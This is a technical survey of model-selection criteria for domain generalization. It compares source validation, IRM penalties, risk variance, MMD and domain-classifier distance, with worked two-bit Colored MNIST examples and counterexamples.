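# Invariance penalties and domain discrepancy as criteria for choosing models that generalize to new domains

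## Choosing a model when the new domain is unseen

Domain generalization is the task of training a model on data from several sources so that it predicts well on data from a source not used in training. Each source, such as a hospital, a camera site or a drawing style, is a domain with its own distribution of inputs and labels. In *Rural Readiness*, Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026) consider diagnostic tools that large research hospitals build from their own patients' lab results and vital signs. A tool built at one hospital can do markedly worse at another because hospitals differ in specimen handling and chemical batches, and their patients differ in diet and genes. A rural clinic with too few records to train its own tool has to use one built elsewhere.

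Training usually produces many candidate models, which differ in algorithm, in hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate, fixed before training starts) and in checkpoint (a copy saved at a particular point in training). *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers 540 training runs with 51 checkpoints each. Picking one candidate is called model selection. The usual method is to hold back some data and keep the candidate with the highest accuracy on them. This works because the held-back data follow the same distribution as the data the model will meet in use. In domain generalization, no data from the domain of use, called the unseen domain, are available when the model must be chosen.

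### Three selection methods and one bad case

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argues that a domain generalization algorithm is incomplete without a rule for choosing its hyperparameters. The paper introduces DomainBed, a test suite of seven image datasets, and compares nine training algorithms on it under three selection methods.

The default method is source validation accuracy. The experimenter holds out a small part of each training domain, trains the candidate models on the rest, and keeps the one with the highest accuracy on the combined held-out data. This method assumes that the unseen domain resembles the training domains.

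Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation holds out one training domain at a time. With three training domains, the experimenter trains three models with the same hyperparameters, tests each on the domain it wasn't trained on, and averages the three accuracies. The experimenter then trains a final model on all three domains, using the hyperparameters with the best average. This assumes that the training domains and the unseen domain come from the same population of domains.

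The test-domain oracle selects the model with the highest accuracy on labelled data from the unseen domain. Nobody choosing a model in practice has such data, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not accept the oracle as a valid way to benchmark. They allowed it 20 test-domain evaluations per algorithm, one for each hyperparameter setting. The oracle is useful for showing roughly how good a model could have been chosen from the candidates.

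Colored MNIST, a synthetic dataset of handwritten digits, shows most clearly how much the results of the three methods can differ. The label records whether the digit is low (0–4) or high (5–9), with a quarter of the labels flipped at random, so shape alone can give at most 75% accuracy. Each digit is red or green, and in the three domains the color disagrees with the label for 10%, 20% and 90% of the images. Color is therefore a spurious feature, one whose relation to the label changes between domains. DomainBed hides each domain in turn and trains on the other two. The table gives accuracy on the hidden domain, in percent, for two training methods. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) is ordinary training, which minimizes average loss over the pooled data. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) adds a penalty meant to discourage reliance on features like color.

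| Selection method | Training | 0.1 hidden | 0.2 hidden | 0.9 hidden | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source validation | ERM | 72.7 | 73.2 | 10.0 | 52.0 |
| Source validation | IRM | 72.0 | 73.2 | 10.1 | 51.8 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | ERM | 46.0 | 46.6 | 10.0 | 34.2 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | IRM | 49.3 | 49.5 | 10.0 | 36.3 |
| Oracle | ERM | 72.3 | 73.1 | 30.0 | 58.5 |
| Oracle | IRM | 72.7 | 72.8 | 65.2 | 70.2 |

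In the column for the hidden domain 0.9, a classifier that uses only color scores 10%. Source validation selected such a classifier whether the training method was ERM or IRM. In the IRM searches, however, the oracle found candidates with an average accuracy of 65.2%, so those searches contained models that had largely stopped using color. The 55-point difference comes from the selection method alone.

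Leave-one-domain-out seems closer to the real task but does even worse on average. This is probably because hiding domain 0.1 leaves 0.2 and 0.9, where color predicts opposite labels. A model trained on either does badly on the other, so the rule favors candidates that do no better than chance.

Colored MNIST was designed to be an extreme case. Averaged over all seven datasets, ERM scores 67.0% with source validation, 63.8% with leave-one-domain-out and 68.9% with the oracle. On PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, it scores 85.7%, 83.3% and 87.1%. No algorithm beat ERM's average by more than about a point under any one selection method. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) still treats the strong performance of plain pooled training (ERM) as a puzzle.

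Later attempts to improve model selection using held-out training domains have gained little. Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, used two image datasets to develop a two-stage rule. The rule shortlists the 16 of 64 configurations with the highest source validation accuracy, then picks the one with the highest robustness score, which is accuracy on left-out training domains minus its standard deviation across those domains. Zaveri fixed the rule before testing it on two more datasets, where it beat source validation by 0.097 percentage points across 14 hidden domains (95% interval −0.685 to +0.960). The rule's choice had a better robustness score than the source-validation choice in all 14 cases, but better accuracy on the hidden domain in only five.

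### The two-bit problem

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reduces Colored MNIST to a problem small enough to work out by hand. The label Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input has two bits, each equal to Y or −Y. The stable bit, which stands for the digit's shape, is −Y with probability 0.25 in every domain. The color bit is −Y with probability 0.1 in one training domain, 0.2 in the other, and 0.9 in the test domain. The loss is half the squared difference between the model's output and Y, and the sign of the output is the predicted class.

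The three relevant predictors are ERM, the invariant predictor and the zero predictor. ERM pools the training domains, where the color bit is wrong 15% of the time on average, and outputs the expected value of Y given both bits. This is 0.889 when both bits are +1 and −0.308 when the stable bit is +1 and the color bit is −1. Reversing both bits reverses the sign, so when the bits disagree, ERM's output has the same sign as the color bit. The invariant predictor ignores color and outputs half the stable bit, +0.5 or −0.5. In general, a predictor is invariant if the same final classifier is optimal for its features in every domain considered. This predictor is invariant because its only feature is the stable bit, and the expected value of Y given that bit is the same in every domain. The zero predictor always outputs 0.

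| Predictor | Loss, training domain 0.1 | Loss, training domain 0.2 | Loss, test domain 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.167 | 0.269 | 0.985 |
| Invariant | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Zero | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The test losses come from Kamath and colleagues, and the training losses follow from the same definitions. In the test domain, ERM predicts the wrong class 90% of the time and does worse than a predictor that has learned nothing.

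Source validation cannot detect this failure, because ERM is 90% and 80% accurate in the two training domains, while the invariant predictor is only 75% accurate. Leave-one-domain-out validation also favors the model that uses color. A model trained on either domain follows color and scores 80% or 90% on the other, for an average of 85% against the invariant predictor's 75%. The training data can still be used to tell the two predictors apart, because ERM's loss differs between the domains and the invariant predictor's does not. A selection rule that favored equal loss across domains, and accepted some loss of accuracy in return, would choose correctly here.

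### Three scores that look for steadiness

A selection score is a number computed for each candidate model in order to pick one. Three such scores are meant to capture information that accuracy leaves out, and some form of each is also used as a penalty during training.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduced the IRM penalty. The paper gives the example of a classifier that tells cows from camels. If 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on green pasture and 90% in another's, the link between green and "cow" is strong but varies, so a model should discard it. The features that make a cow recognizable on any background should not vary. The penalty measures how steeply the loss in each training domain would change if the model's output were rescaled slightly. A penalty of zero means that this slope is zero in every training domain. Arjovsky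 and colleagues thought invariance could connect data to causes because it is "a statistically testable quantity". They also expected correlations that hold across training domains to hold in new ones, provided the domains vary in certain ways.

The other two scores don't use class labels. They compare the representation, meaning the features a model computes from an input before its final classifier, across domains. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is a distance between two samples of features. Domain-classifier accuracy is how often a separate classifier, trained to predict an input's domain from its features, is correct. If its accuracy is no better than chance, the features contain little information about the hospital or camera that this classifier can use, and the hope is that inputs from a new hospital will produce similar features. A bound due to Ben-David and colleagues gives theoretical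 support for this hope. It limits the error on a new domain by the sum of the error on the training domain, a measure of the distance between the two domains, and a term for how well any single classifier can perform on both.

Invariance penalties and discrepancy scores reflect different ideas of what should stay the same across domains, and they can conflict. Suppose age predicts a disease in the same way everywhere, but one hospital treats older patients. Features that keep the age information will then differ between hospitals, which worsens the model's discrepancy score. Arjovsky and colleagues objected in 2019 that matching distributions may enforce the wrong invariance, because the distribution of a truly causal feature can change between domains.

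Such penalties could be used to judge models as well as to train them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz already mention a proposal by Albuquerque and colleagues to select models by the training loss, which often includes the algorithm's own penalty. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) make the most hopeful general claim in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, where they write that the penalties of invariant learning could all serve to "reflect whether a model captures the invariance or not". They add that evaluation has a practical advantage, since a score for judging models need not be something a training algorithm can optimize. They are more careful about a zero IRM penalty, which they take to mean that the representation is optimal across the training domains. The survey cites no experiment that settles whether this carries over to an unseen domain.

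### What a low score might mean

"A low score is a good sign" can mean at least three things, and evidence against one of them may leave the others standing.

*Sufficiency* is the claim that a model with a low score will generalize. One model with a low score and poor accuracy on the new domain refutes it. A candidate is a predictor that uses no features, which Arjovsky and colleagues themselves noted is invariant but nearly useless. In the two-bit problem, this is the zero predictor.

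*Necessity* is the claim that a model must have a low score to generalize. A single model that generalizes despite a high score would disprove it. If only necessity holds, the score can rule out candidates, but choosing among the rest requires another criterion.

*Ranking* is the claim that, among the candidate models, lower scores tend to go with higher accuracy on the new domain. It is a statistical claim, so individual exceptions don't refute it. Someone choosing a model mostly needs this claim, because a selector can be useful even if neither of the other two holds. The usual measure is the Spearman correlation, which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

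A validation rule can correlate well with hidden-domain accuracy and still choose poorly, because the choice depends on the order of the few best candidates, while the correlation depends on all of them. Zaveri measured this on eight tasks where the hidden-domain accuracy of all 64 configurations was known. Ranking by mean accuracy on left-out domains had an average Spearman correlation of 0.824 with hidden-domain accuracy, but its top pick was 2.063 points below the best configuration. Subtracting the standard deviation lowered the correlation to 0.747 but improved the pick, which was 1.161 points below the best. Plain source validation did best on both measures, with a correlation of 0.874 and a pick 0.943 points below the best.

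A low score may be weaker evidence when the model was trained to minimize it. When the IRM penalty is part of the training objective, the optimizer will lower it by whatever route is easiest, which may not involve dropping the color. A low penalty in a model that wasn't trained to have one could be better evidence of invariance. The DomainBed results are therefore only indirect evidence about selecting models by these scores. They show that training with an IRM or MMD penalty and then selecting on accuracy hardly improves on ERM. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz did not test whether selecting the lowest penalty would have found the good IRM models that source validation missed. Even among finished models, selecting the lowest of many noisy scores is a form of optimization, and it will sometimes pick a model that scored low by chance.

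Finally, MMD and domain-classifier accuracy can compare the training domains either with each other or with unlabelled inputs from the new domain. The formula is the same, but the two comparisons give very different information. In the two-bit problem, the stable bit and the color bit agree for 70% of the inputs in one training domain and 65% in the other, so the two domains look much alike. In the test domain the bits agree for 30%, so a batch of unlabelled test inputs would show that something had changed, although not which bit to trust. Researchers call the setting where such inputs are available unsupervised domain adaptation. Yu and colleagues give the example of a diagnostic system trained on patients from Beijing and Shanghai, which a hospital in Guangzhou can try on its own unlabelled scans before using it. A good result for a score computed with those scans isn't evidence that the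 same score works when computed on Beijing and Shanghai alone. The IRM penalty can't use unlabelled inputs, because the loss it depends on needs labels.

### Why every score needs an assumption

Liu and colleagues state a proposition that no score computed from training domains alone can always identify the best model. If a finite set of candidates includes at least two models that give different predictions for some input x, and the unseen domain can be anything, then no selector that uses only training domains will, with probability one, pick a candidate with the highest accuracy for every possible unseen domain.

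The proof uses two possible unseen domains. Every case in both is the input x, but the correct label is the prediction of one model, A, in the first domain and of the other model, B, in the second. The best candidates in the first domain are those that agree with A on x, and in the second those that agree with B, so no candidate is best in both. The training data are the same in either case, so the selector behaves the same way and cannot be certain to choose a best candidate for both domains. Choosing at random doesn't help, because the selection probabilities would also be the same.

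Domains that repeat a single case are artificial, but the two-bit problem shows the same thing with ordinary domains. The invariant predictor is the right choice when the color bit is wrong 90% of the time. If color noise in the new domain were 0.05 instead, ERM would be right in 95% of cases and the invariant predictor in 75%. Predicting from color is more accurate whenever color noise is below 0.25, and nothing in the training data shows whether the next domain will be below that threshold. The argument for the invariant predictor is based on the worst case, since its loss is 0.375 in all these domains, while ERM's can rise to nearly 1 or more. Someone who expects the next domain to resemble the last two has good reason to prefer ERM.

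Dwork and colleagues make a similar point using hospitals as an example. If all the observed hospitals are identical and the new one differs markedly, the observed ones give little reason to expect a model to succeed there. They therefore ask only that a model do about as well on the new domain as the worst predictor that the training domains have not ruled out. This guarantee becomes empty when the training domains are uninformative.

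The proposition does not rule out scores that work when domains differ in limited ways, as Liu and colleagues stress, but each score depends on its own assumption about those differences. Choosing by the IRM penalty requires assuming that a relation between features and label that held steady across the training domains will hold in the new one. Choosing by discrepancy scores computed on the training domains requires assuming that features that look alike across those domains will also look alike in the new domain, and that when they do, they will have the same relation to the label.

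## The invariant risk minimization penalty and what a zero value proves

Invariance is hard to measure directly, because an exact check requires finding the best classifier for a model's features in every training domain. The IRM penalty is a substitute that takes less computation. Arjovsky and colleagues derived it from the definition of an invariant predictor, but one step in the derivation gives some predictors a penalty of zero even though they aren't invariant.

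### From the definition to the penalty

A predictor consists of a representation Φ and a final classifier w, and it is invariant if the same w is optimal on Φ in every domain. For squared and logistic loss, the best output for a feature value depends only on the average label of the inputs that have it. Invariance therefore requires any feature value that occurs in two domains to have the same mean label, E[Y | Φ(X)], in both. This doesn't constrain feature values that occur in only one domain, so a predictor can satisfy the condition by memorizing training examples.

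The original IRM problem is to find the Φ and w with the lowest total training loss among the pairs where w is optimal on Φ in every training domain. The problem has two levels because every candidate Φ requires a separate optimization in each domain.

Arjovsky and colleagues first replaced the constraint with a penalty on how far w is from optimal. With a linear w and squared loss, the best classifier in a domain has a formula, so the penalty could be the distance between w and that classifier. They show that this distance is a poor penalty, using a representation that multiplies a spurious feature by a number c. As c shrinks, the best classifier compensates with an ever larger weight, so the distance jumps at c = 0, where the representation becomes invariant. The distance also falls towards zero as c grows large. They therefore measured how far w violates the equation E[ΦΦᵀ]w = E[ΦY], which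 holds exactly when w is optimal. That quantity varies smoothly with c and reaches its minimum at c = 0.

The next problem was that one can multiply the features by a small number and divide w by the same number. The predictor stays the same, but the penalty shrinks towards zero. Fixing w in advance removes this freedom, though rescaling the whole output still changes the penalty. Fixing w costs nothing in principle, because a change to the features can make up for any non-zero choice of w. Arjovsky and colleagues then showed that for linear predictors w can simply be the number 1. Φ is now the whole predictor, written f from here on, and the question in each domain is whether multiplying its output by something other than 1 would lower the loss. To cover other convex losses, they took the slope of the loss with respect to the multiplier and squared it:

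IRM penalty of f = sum over training domains e of [slope of Lₑ(w·f) with respect to w, at w = 1]²

The training method called IRMv1 adds this penalty, times a weight, to the total training loss.

According to Kamath and colleagues, a zero penalty may not prove invariance because the method replaces arbitrary classifiers with linear ones, which can admit predictors that are not invariant. Replacing linear classifiers of any size with a single multiplier does not add to the problem, since both admit exactly the same predictors. Arjovsky and colleagues knew of one problem case, a representation that is always zero, and expected the training loss to rule it out. They left open whether there are non-invariant predictors that neither the loss nor the penalty would discard.

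### The penalty on the two-bit problem

With the loss ½(f − Y)², multiplying the output by w gives ½E[(wf − Y)²]. The slope with respect to w is E[(wf − Y)f], which at w = 1 equals E[f²] − E[fY]. Each domain therefore contributes

(E[f²] − E[fY])²

to the penalty. The best multiplier in a domain is E[fY]/E[f²], so the contribution is zero when the output already has the right scale for that domain. A negative slope means that larger outputs would lower the loss, and a positive slope that smaller ones would.

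In the two-bit problem with label noise 0.25, the invariant predictor outputs +0.5 or −0.5, so E[f²] is 0.25. Its product with Y is 0.5 for three quarters of the inputs and −0.5 for the rest, so E[fY] is also 0.25. The slope is zero whatever the color noise. For ERM, the color noise matters:

| Domain (color noise) | E[f²] | E[fY] | Slope | Squared slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, 0.1 | 0.5815 | 0.6239 | −0.0424 | 0.0018 |
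| Training, 0.2 | 0.5467 | 0.5043 | +0.0424 | 0.0018 |
| Test, 0.9 | 0.3033 | −0.3333 | +0.6366 | 0.4053 |

ERM minimizes the loss on the pooled data, so rescaling its outputs cannot lower that loss, and the two training slopes must be equal and opposite. Its penalty therefore reflects only how much the best scale differs between the training domains. The difference is small: the first domain's loss would be lowest with outputs 7% larger, and the second's with outputs 8% smaller.

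The penalty ranks the invariant predictor ahead of ERM here, as intended. But we can't tell from the value 0.0018 that ERM will misclassify 90% of the test inputs. The squared slope is 225 times as large on the test domain, but computing it requires test labels. The penalty also gives the invariant predictor and the zero predictor the same score, even in this favorable case.

### A zero penalty with a higher test loss than ERM

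Kamath and colleagues then changed the label noise to 0.1 and the color noise in the two training domains to 0.2 and 0.25. Color noise in the test domain is still 0.9. The stable bit now predicts the label better than color does in training, which ought to make the problem easier.

Consider predictors of the form w₁ × stable bit + w₂ × color bit. Write a for 1 − 2 × label noise, which is 0.8, and b for 1 − 2 × color noise, which is 0.6 and 0.5 in the training domains. The slope is zero when

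w₁² + w₂² + 2ab·w₁w₂ = a·w₁ + b·w₂.

Subtracting one training domain's equation from the other's leaves 2a·w₁w₂ = w₂. If w₂ = 0, the solutions are the zero predictor and the invariant predictor, which has w₁ = 0.8. Otherwise, w₁ = 1/(2a) = 0.625 and w₂ = ±0.331. These two predictors use color and still have a penalty of exactly zero. Léon Bottou, a coauthor of the original IRM paper, supplied this derivation after Kamath and colleagues had found the solutions numerically.

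| Predictor | Stable weight | Color weight | Mean training loss | Penalty per domain | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative color weight | 0.625 | −0.331 | 0.341 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Invariant | 0.8 | 0 | 0.180 | 0 | 0.18 |
| ERM | 0.692 | 0.246 | 0.156 | 0.0000017 | 0.30 |
| Positive color weight | 0.625 | 0.331 | 0.159 | 0 | 0.38 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.50 |

Kamath and colleagues report a test loss of 0.28 for ERM, but their predictor gives 0.30. *Invariant Correlation of Representation with Label* (Jin, Mu and colleagues, 2024) also reports 0.30 for the same problem.

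Four predictors tie for the lowest penalty here, with test losses from 0.12 to 0.50. Choosing the lowest penalty excludes only ERM, whose test loss falls between theirs. Breaking the tie by training loss selects the predictor with the positive color weight, which does worse than ERM on the test domain. That predictor is also the solution to the IRM problem with a scalar classifier. As the penalty weight in IRMv1 rises from zero towards infinity, the solution moves from ERM to this predictor and depends more and more on color. This result answers the question Arjovsky and colleagues left open.

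More training domains would not help. For any fixed predictor in this problem, the slope changes linearly with the color noise, so a predictor with zero slope at two noise levels has zero slope at all of them. The predictor with the positive color weight therefore has zero penalty on the test domain too. Kamath and colleagues found that scalar IRM still selects it however many training domains there are, as long as their color noise is below 0.28.

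The example shows that a zero penalty can go with a poor loss, but the four non-zero predictors are equally accurate. The stable weight is larger than the color weight in every row except the last, so these four all predict the same class as the stable bit and are right 90% of the time in every domain. They differ only in confidence. The two solutions that use color also exist only when label noise is below about 0.146 or above 0.854, so they don't arise in the original problem, where label noise is 0.25. With logistic loss, a similar failure appears when label noise is below about 0.077.

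Kamath and colleagues also trained small neural networks on image versions of both problems, running each method 100 times with random hyperparameters. On the original Colored MNIST, networks trained with IRMv1 had clearly lower test losses than those trained with ERM. But the network with the lowest IRMv1 objective on the training domains, using a penalty weight of one million, did notably worse on the test domain than the zero predictor. On the version with less label noise, the two methods did about equally well. The predicted disadvantage of IRMv1 was clearest in a network that processed shape and color separately, on a variant where color was the stable feature.

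### Why one slope per domain is not enough

Invariance requires the mean label for each output value to match across domains. The penalty checks a single weighted average per domain, in which errors at different output values can cancel. In the predictor with the positive color weight, they do. When the stable bit is +1, it outputs 0.956 if the color bit agrees and 0.294 if it doesn't. The table compares these outputs with the correct mean labels. The last two columns give the two contributions to the slope, each of which is the output times its error, weighted by how often the case occurs. (Reversing both bits gives the same figures with the signs of the outputs and labels reversed.)

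| Color noise | Mean label, bits agree | Mean label, bits disagree | Slope from agreement | Slope from disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.946 | 0.385 | +0.007 | −0.007 |
| 0.25 | 0.929 | 0.500 | +0.018 | −0.018 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.976 | +0.164 | −0.164 |

The outputs are too high when the bits agree and too low when they disagree. In the test domain both errors are huge, but they still cancel exactly.

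Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, explain the same weakness in terms of small changes to the output. A predictor is fully invariant if no small change to its output, of any shape, would lower the loss in any domain. For squared loss, this requires E[Y | f] = f in each domain. These are separate conditions, but they share the same right-hand side, so E[Y | f] must be the same in every domain. IRMv1 considers only one kind of change, rescaling, which weakens the condition to E[fY] = E[f²]. This right-hand side is an average over the domain and can vary between domains, so the condition doesn't force E[Y | f] to be the same across them. Requiring the slopes of the loss under rescaling to be equal across domains, instead of zero, doesn't fix this. In the example Huh and Baidya worked through, a non-invariant solution remained and had a lower training loss than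 the invariant one.

Their alternative compares domains directly, requiring E[fY] to be the same in each. In the two-bit problem, E[fY] is a·w₁ + b·w₂, which is equal across the training domains only if the color weight is zero. This rules out both predictors that use color, but the zero predictor still passes. The method also assumes that the classes are equally common in every domain, which would often be false for hospitals.

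A more recent paper, *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025), also concludes that IRMv1 does not reliably achieve invariance and can overfit to spurious features. It proposes keeping the penalty but extrapolating it beyond the training distributions to simulate a more varied set of domains.

### When the invariance is real

Even an exact test for invariance would not always find the best model. Kamath and colleagues construct a family of domains with two features. In every domain, the mean label given either feature is 0.3 times that feature, so a predictor based on either one is invariant. The first predictor has a loss of 0.47 in every domain. The second has a loss below 0.47 in some domains, but in others its loss approaches 0.5, the loss from always predicting zero. If the second predictor's loss is below 0.47 in all the training domains, IRM selects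 it because its training loss is lower, even though its worst-case loss is no better than that of always predicting zero.

A relation can also hold in every training domain and fail elsewhere, however many training domains there are. Kamath and colleagues give an example with infinitely many training domains, all with label noise 0.1, where the noise starts to change just beyond the range covered by training. They also prove that invariance can extend to unseen domains when inputs and labels take finitely many values and the probabilities depend on the domain's settings through an analytic function, one smooth enough that its values on any small region determine the rest. Exact invariance in almost any two training domains then carries over to the whole family. Their proof for the scalar condition behind the penalty needs a continuum of training domains.

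In other problems the penalty does little to distinguish between models, because an ideal ERM predictor is already invariant. This happens when the mean label given the full input is the same in every domain. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020) prove in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* that ERM and IRM then converge to the same predictor and need similar amounts of data. They suggest that images labelled by people may often meet this condition, because someone labelling a photo of an animal looks at the animal and ignores the background. Colored MNIST is different because its color is generated from the label.

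### Good predictors with a score above zero

A nonzero penalty is not enough to rule out a predictor, because the penalty is computed from a sample, and a predictor that is exactly invariant in the population will hardly ever be exactly invariant in the sample. Kamath and colleagues illustrate this by slightly changing the label noise in three training domains from 0.25 to 0.245, 0.255 and 0.251. Scalar IRM then selects the zero predictor. The invariant predictor's slopes in the perturbed domains are −0.005, +0.005 and +0.001, so its total penalty is about 0.00005, and a rule that picks the smallest penalty would reject it.

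The penalty needs more data when the true differences are smaller. With n examples from a domain, the invariant predictor's squared slope averages 0.1875/n in the original two-bit problem. This noise is as large as ERM's true value of 0.0018 at about 100 examples, so a few thousand examples would separate the two comfortably. In the problem with label noise 0.1, the average is 0.2304/n and ERM's true value is 0.0000017, so the two are equal at about 130,000 examples per domain. Arjovsky and colleagues remove the upward bias by multiplying the slopes from two separate batches, but the resulting estimate still varies from sample to sample and can be negative.

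Risk variance, the variance of a model's loss across the training domains, is the obvious alternative. With m domains, it is

(1/m) × sum over domains of (loss in the domain − average loss)²

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) introduced the variance of losses across training domains as a penalty, in a method called V-REx, and proved that equal losses can be enough to identify causal structure under suitable conditions. The variance does well on the two-bit problems. In the original problem, ERM scores 0.0026 and the invariant predictor scores 0. In the one with less label noise, ERM scores 0.00003, both color-using predictors score 0.00007, and the invariant predictor again scores 0. Jin and colleagues confirm that V-REx with a very large penalty weight finds the invariant predictor in that problem, while IRMv1 does not. The zero predictor also gets a perfect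 score of 0, because its loss is 0.5 in every domain.

Requiring equal losses across domains can penalize a correct model, because its loss will be higher wherever the cases are harder. The paper that introduced V-REx acknowledges that the method can't distinguish underfitting from inherently noisy data, and that IRM has the advantage when some domains are harder than others. *Weighted Risk Invariance* (Wong, Gleason and colleagues, 2024) tests this on a version of Colored MNIST in which the labels are noisier for some digits than for others. It compares two simple predictors, one using only the digit and one using only the color. When all domains had the same mix of digits, risk variance was 0 for the digit predictor and 0.0054 for the color predictor. When some domains contained more of the hard digits, it was 0.0011 for the digit predictor and 0.0004 for the color predictor, so the wrong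 predictor scored better even though the digit's relation to the label had not changed.

This does not affect the population IRM penalty. The mean label for each digit is still the same in every domain, so a predictor that outputs that mean has zero slope everywhere. In practice, however, Wong and colleagues found that for classifiers that relied slightly on a spurious feature, the IRM penalty changed considerably with the amount of shift in the stable feature. Ideally, it would have stayed clearly above zero. They attribute this to averaging the slope over the whole dataset, which can hide violations confined to a small part of it.

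Jin and colleagues found a case that affects both scores. They kept label noise at 0.1 but added random noise to the observed bits, with a different distribution in each training domain, as if snow covered the animals in one set of photographs and water covered them in the other. The best linear predictor that uses only the stable bit then has a penalty of about 0.000035 per domain, still lower than ERM's, which works out at about 0.000075. But risk variance is higher for the stable-bit predictor (0.0000088) than for ERM (0.0000014), so it ranks the two in the wrong order. When they trained with either penalty at a very large weight, they got the zero predictor.

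This result depends on restricting the model to linear functions. The added noise is far too small to flip the apparent sign of a bit, so a predictor that output 0.8 times the sign of the noisy stable bit would have a penalty and a risk variance of almost exactly zero. Jin and colleagues propose comparing the covariance between output and label across domains instead. For centered outputs, this covariance is the quantity that Huh and Baidya use, and independent input noise does not change it.

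### What the positive theorems assume

Arjovsky and colleagues proved that invariance on the training domains can be enough to guarantee invariance on all domains. Their theorem assumes that the label is a linear function of some hidden stable variables plus independent noise with mean zero. The model observes a linear mixture of the stable variables and other variables, and the others may be correlated with the noise in any way. A linear map must be able to recover the stable variables exactly from this mixture. For d inputs and a representation of rank r (the number of independent features it computes), the theorem requires more than d − r + d/r training domains in "linear general position", which means roughly that each new domain rules out predictors that the earlier ones did not. Under these conditions, a linear representation of rank r gives an invariant predictor across all domains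 exactly when its classifier is optimal in every training domain. For a single feature, the classifier is optimal in every training domain exactly when the IRM penalty is zero.

The theorem does not cover the counterexamples, for different reasons. The two-bit problem flips a bit's sign, which Kamath and colleagues point out is not the same as adding independent noise. It also violates general position, and this violation allows predictors that use color. Its domains differ only in color noise, so domains beyond the first two add no new constraint. The example with two rival invariant predictors also violates general position, since that condition would leave only one of them. The zero predictor is excluded because the representation must have rank at least one. The example with noisy inputs falls outside the theorem because no linear map recovers the stable bit exactly.

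The theorem also requires many training domains, more than 2d − 1 for a linear predictor with one feature. The reduced Colored MNIST images in the original experiments have 392 input values, so such a predictor would need at least 784 domains. Arjovsky and colleagues call their theorem pessimistic and note that two domains were often enough in their experiments. They tried but failed to prove a version for non-linear representations.

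The penalty measured during model selection is never exactly zero, so the result of Ahuja and colleagues, which covers small nonzero values, is more applicable. Under assumptions similar to those of Arjovsky and colleagues, they prove that if a predictor's average squared slope is at most some small ε, its coefficients are within √ε of the ideal ones. With sampled data, the guarantee holds with high probability if the number of examples grows in proportion to 1/ε², so halving the guaranteed distance takes 16 times as much data. The result extends to labels that are polynomial functions of the stable variables, but the number of domains must then grow as the number of inputs raised to the polynomial's degree. An earlier version of the proof contained an error, which Ahuja and colleagues corrected without changing the main findings.

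Two of the guarantee's assumptions matter most here. The first is that every candidate's coefficient vector has at least a fixed minimum size, which excludes the zero predictor. The second is a stricter form of general position, which requires the training domains to vary enough that any predictor far from the ideal one has a noticeable penalty. The two-bit problems show how much the guarantee depends on these assumptions. In the original problem, ERM's average squared slope is 0.0018, so if the guarantee applied, ERM's weights could be at most about 0.04 from the invariant predictor's. The actual distance is 0.63. In the problem with less label noise, the guarantee would allow a distance of 0.0013, but the actual distance is 0.27.

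## Domain discrepancy and the error bound behind it

The theoretical case for using maximum mean discrepancy and domain-classifier accuracy to choose models comes from an upper bound on a model's error in a new domain. The bound is correct, but computing one of its terms requires labels from the new domain, and that term can differ between candidate models.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

A kernel k(x, y) measures how similar two feature vectors are. The Gaussian kernel equals 1 when the vectors are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate that depends on a chosen width. The squared MMD between domains P and Q is

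MMD² = mean of k within P + mean of k within Q − 2 × mean of k between P and Q

Each mean is over pairs of independent draws. If P and Q have the same distribution, a pair from different domains is on average as similar as a pair from the same domain, so the result is zero.

*A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) describes MMD as the largest difference between the two domains in the expected value of any function from a set determined by the kernel. The choice of kernel therefore limits what MMD can detect. MMD can be zero for two different distributions unless the kernel is "characteristic", as *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025) notes. Gaussian and Laplacian kernels are characteristic, according to *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021). A linear kernel, which is the dot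 product of two vectors, is not characteristic, because MMD with this kernel compares only the domains' means.

Suppose a model for the two-bit problem keeps both bits as its features. A Gaussian kernel of a particular width gives two inputs a similarity of 1 if they are identical, ½ if one bit differs and ¼ if both do. The mean similarity is 0.5725 within the training domain with color noise 0.1, 0.5681 within the one with color noise 0.2, and 0.5700 between the two, so their squared MMD is 0.0006. The squared MMD between the first training domain and the test domain is 0.04, which is 64 times as large. A linear kernel gives a squared MMD of zero for both comparisons, because each bit averages zero in every domain.

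### The distance from a domain classifier

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2007), in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, take equal numbers of inputs from two domains and convert the lowest error that a domain classifier can reach on them into a distance:

distance = 2(1 − 2 × error)

An accuracy of 50% gives a distance of 0, 75% gives 1 and 100% gives 2. The distance is twice the largest difference between the two domains in the probability of any one set of feature values, considering only sets that some classifier of the chosen type can pick out.

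The type of classifier matters as much here as the kernel does for MMD. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) show in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* that the distance is always zero if only constant classifiers are allowed, and is zero only for identical distributions if every classifier is allowed. In the two-bit problem, the best way to tell the training domains apart is to check whether the bits agree, which they do 70% of the time in one domain and 65% in the other. This rule is 52.5% accurate, which gives a distance of 0.1. A linear classifier can't express this rule. It does best by singling out one of the four combinations of bits, which gives 51.25% accuracy and a distance of 0.05.

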